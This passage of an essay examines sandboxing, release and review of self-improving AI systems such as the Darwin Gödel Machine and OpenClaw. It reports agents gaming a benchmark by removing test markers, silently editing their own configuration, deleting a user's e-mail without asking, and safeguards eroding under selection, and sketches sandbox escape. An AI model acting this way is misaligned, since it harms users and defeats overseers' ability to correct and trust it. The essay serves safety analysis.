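Neither case shows that a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce an attack, since its selection rule does not reward one. But selection matters less when the model is this capable. A takeover in Tierra would have had to arise by accident, whereas a strong model could devise one within a single run if it misunderstood its task, followed an instruction hidden in its material, or found that leaving the sandbox would help its score.

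Researchers who repeat the 2025 experiments with a 2026 model therefore cannot rely on the original safety argument and need separate evidence that the sandbox is secure. Strong models could help provide this evidence by attacking the sandbox before the experiment starts. Sheth and colleagues recommend red teaming, a similar practice that stress-tests the whole open-ended process as it runs, including with environments built to provoke unsafe results. Shimomura told the first Tierra workshop that this kind of testing was necessary.

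### What containment protects once the results leave

Ray always intended to release some of the organisms once breeders had domesticated them. In *Harvest Time*, Ray (1995) adds that the breeders might insert handwritten code. The wild organisms would belong to everyone, and companies would profit from the domesticated ones. He expected some kinds to resist domestication, and pointed out that people ranch alligators for their hides without taming them.

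With this plan, Ray deliberately gave up the containment argument. Neither the invented language nor its interpreter would confine an organism translated into native code. Neutering the organism and preventing mutation would stop it from spreading or changing, but it could still do harm with abilities it already had. To prevent such harm, Ray relied on breeders to reduce "unruly wild behavior". Avida's organisms later showed that selection can produce good behavior that lasts only as long as the test.

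Researchers now publish evolved programs without generations of domestication. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues started from a human-designed program that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Evolution raised its accuracy from 0.561 to 0.601, and they released the result for others to use. A faulty grader can do only limited damage. A coding agent that can run shell commands could do more, and the researchers were more careful with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did not use the evolved agents in real software development. They promised to publish the code with sandboxing on by default, though anyone who downloads it can switch the sandbox off. They also promised to leave out components that grant special access to a computer and to discourage people from running the code unprotected.

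*Mendel Gödel Machine* states that its researchers did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. It calls for a fresh review before anyone runs such agents outside the sandbox, for example on a company's working systems.

Containment during the search still protects the researchers' computers and the outside world from many untested programs, most of which nobody will ever use. It also gives people time to examine the best program and decide whether to release it. But it doesn't make that program safe, since the program may have behaved well only because the container held nothing worth damaging.

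The search may even remove protections that the first agent had. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines what happens to safeguards that the score barely measures when a self-improving system accepts or rejects a change. Suppose an agent's instructions tell it to ask before deleting files, and the current model would ask anyway. Deleting the instruction has no effect that a test could detect, so the system may accept the deletion along with some useful change. The paper notes that such a deletion passes even a check of the agent's behavior, as long as the model stays the same. If a user then runs the agent with a different model, as Zhang and colleagues did to measure performance, it may delete files without asking.

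Some systems also have no clear moment of release, because they keep changing while people use them. Ray had wanted organisms to stop evolving before they reached customers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which keeps evolving its own tools while it works on software problems. Sheth and colleagues discuss reports about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people run on their own accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. Another began deleting a user's e-mail after its instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working memory, and the user could not stop it remotely.

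### What isolation costs

Ray saw that an organism's environment limits what it can become useful for. In *Harvest Time*, he predicted that the reserve would produce agents for navigating networks but was much less likely to produce software for controlling robots or recognizing speech, because the organisms would never encounter the relevant information. The same limit applies to programs evolved in a sandbox. Language models can safely evolve Core War programs in a simulated computer, but those programs are good only at Core War. A search for programs that repair real software needs real software to work on.

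Sheth and colleagues describe a broader conflict between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They support this with examples, not a proof. OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection. One project growing faster than its security does not show that every project must. Turning off the network does not hinder a task that never uses it, and keeping the answers out of the container makes the experiment both safer and more accurate.

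Containment makes an AI less useful when the ability that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers has to be able to change them. Researchers can test it on copies first, but copies differ from the originals, and more faithful copies cost more to build and are likely to contain more private data. Sheth and colleagues suggest allowing freer exploration in art and games, and restricting it in medicine, robotics and other areas where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

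### How much safety has to come first?

Hughes and colleagues think that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that researchers should work on safety while developing open-ended systems because the right solutions may depend on a system's design. They want people to understand what the system produces, to be able to steer it, and to have institutions that can adapt to its discoveries. They call these requirements "minimum specifications" for a system worth building, since people cannot make much use of discoveries they do not understand.

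Their safety discussion suggests borrowing methods that limit how an AI explores and how much it disturbs its surroundings, but does not argue for sandboxing. In 2024, they could still say that the leading open-ended systems operated in narrow simulations, and they warned that the danger would grow when such systems acted directly in the real world. They also admit that informed oversight becomes harder as the systems' products become more complex. This is the main weakness of an approach that relies on understanding those products. The great attraction of Ray's approach was that it did not require anyone to understand the organisms.

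Sheth and colleagues want safety to come before deployment, because approval can go out of date. Let R be the harm that reviewers expect from a product, and ε the most they will accept. Approval fails over time if an early product has R ≤ ε and a later one has R > ε. For example, reviewers who accept an expected loss of up to $1,000 might approve an agent in March, when its expected loss is $200, but by June it could have evolved into a version with an expected loss of $5,000. A single review is not enough for an agent that continues to evolve.

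It is less clear how much they would restrict. In their central statement, they call for addressing the risks "before further development". But in answering critics who fear that safety rules would be ineffective or slow valuable work, they write that they do not want to constrain development broadly. The narrower demand for safety before deployment is easier to defend because it allows contained research to continue. They also recommend sandboxes to reduce risk while oversight methods mature.

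Researchers who build these systems generally consider layered protections adequate for present experiments. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues argue against framing safety solely in terms of "absolute guarantees" and prefer to weigh a system's benefits against how far people are willing to trust it. This approach is more realistic than the "absolute security" Ray claimed, but it makes the case for safety provisional. Zhang and colleagues also warn that self-improving systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them.

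Human review is supposed to catch what the sandbox does not, but its value depends on which changes people see. *Infinity Machine* holds a self-modification for review if its gain in score is suspiciously large. That rule might have caught the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that jumped to a perfect score by removing the markers, but it would not catch a change that removes a safeguard without affecting the score.
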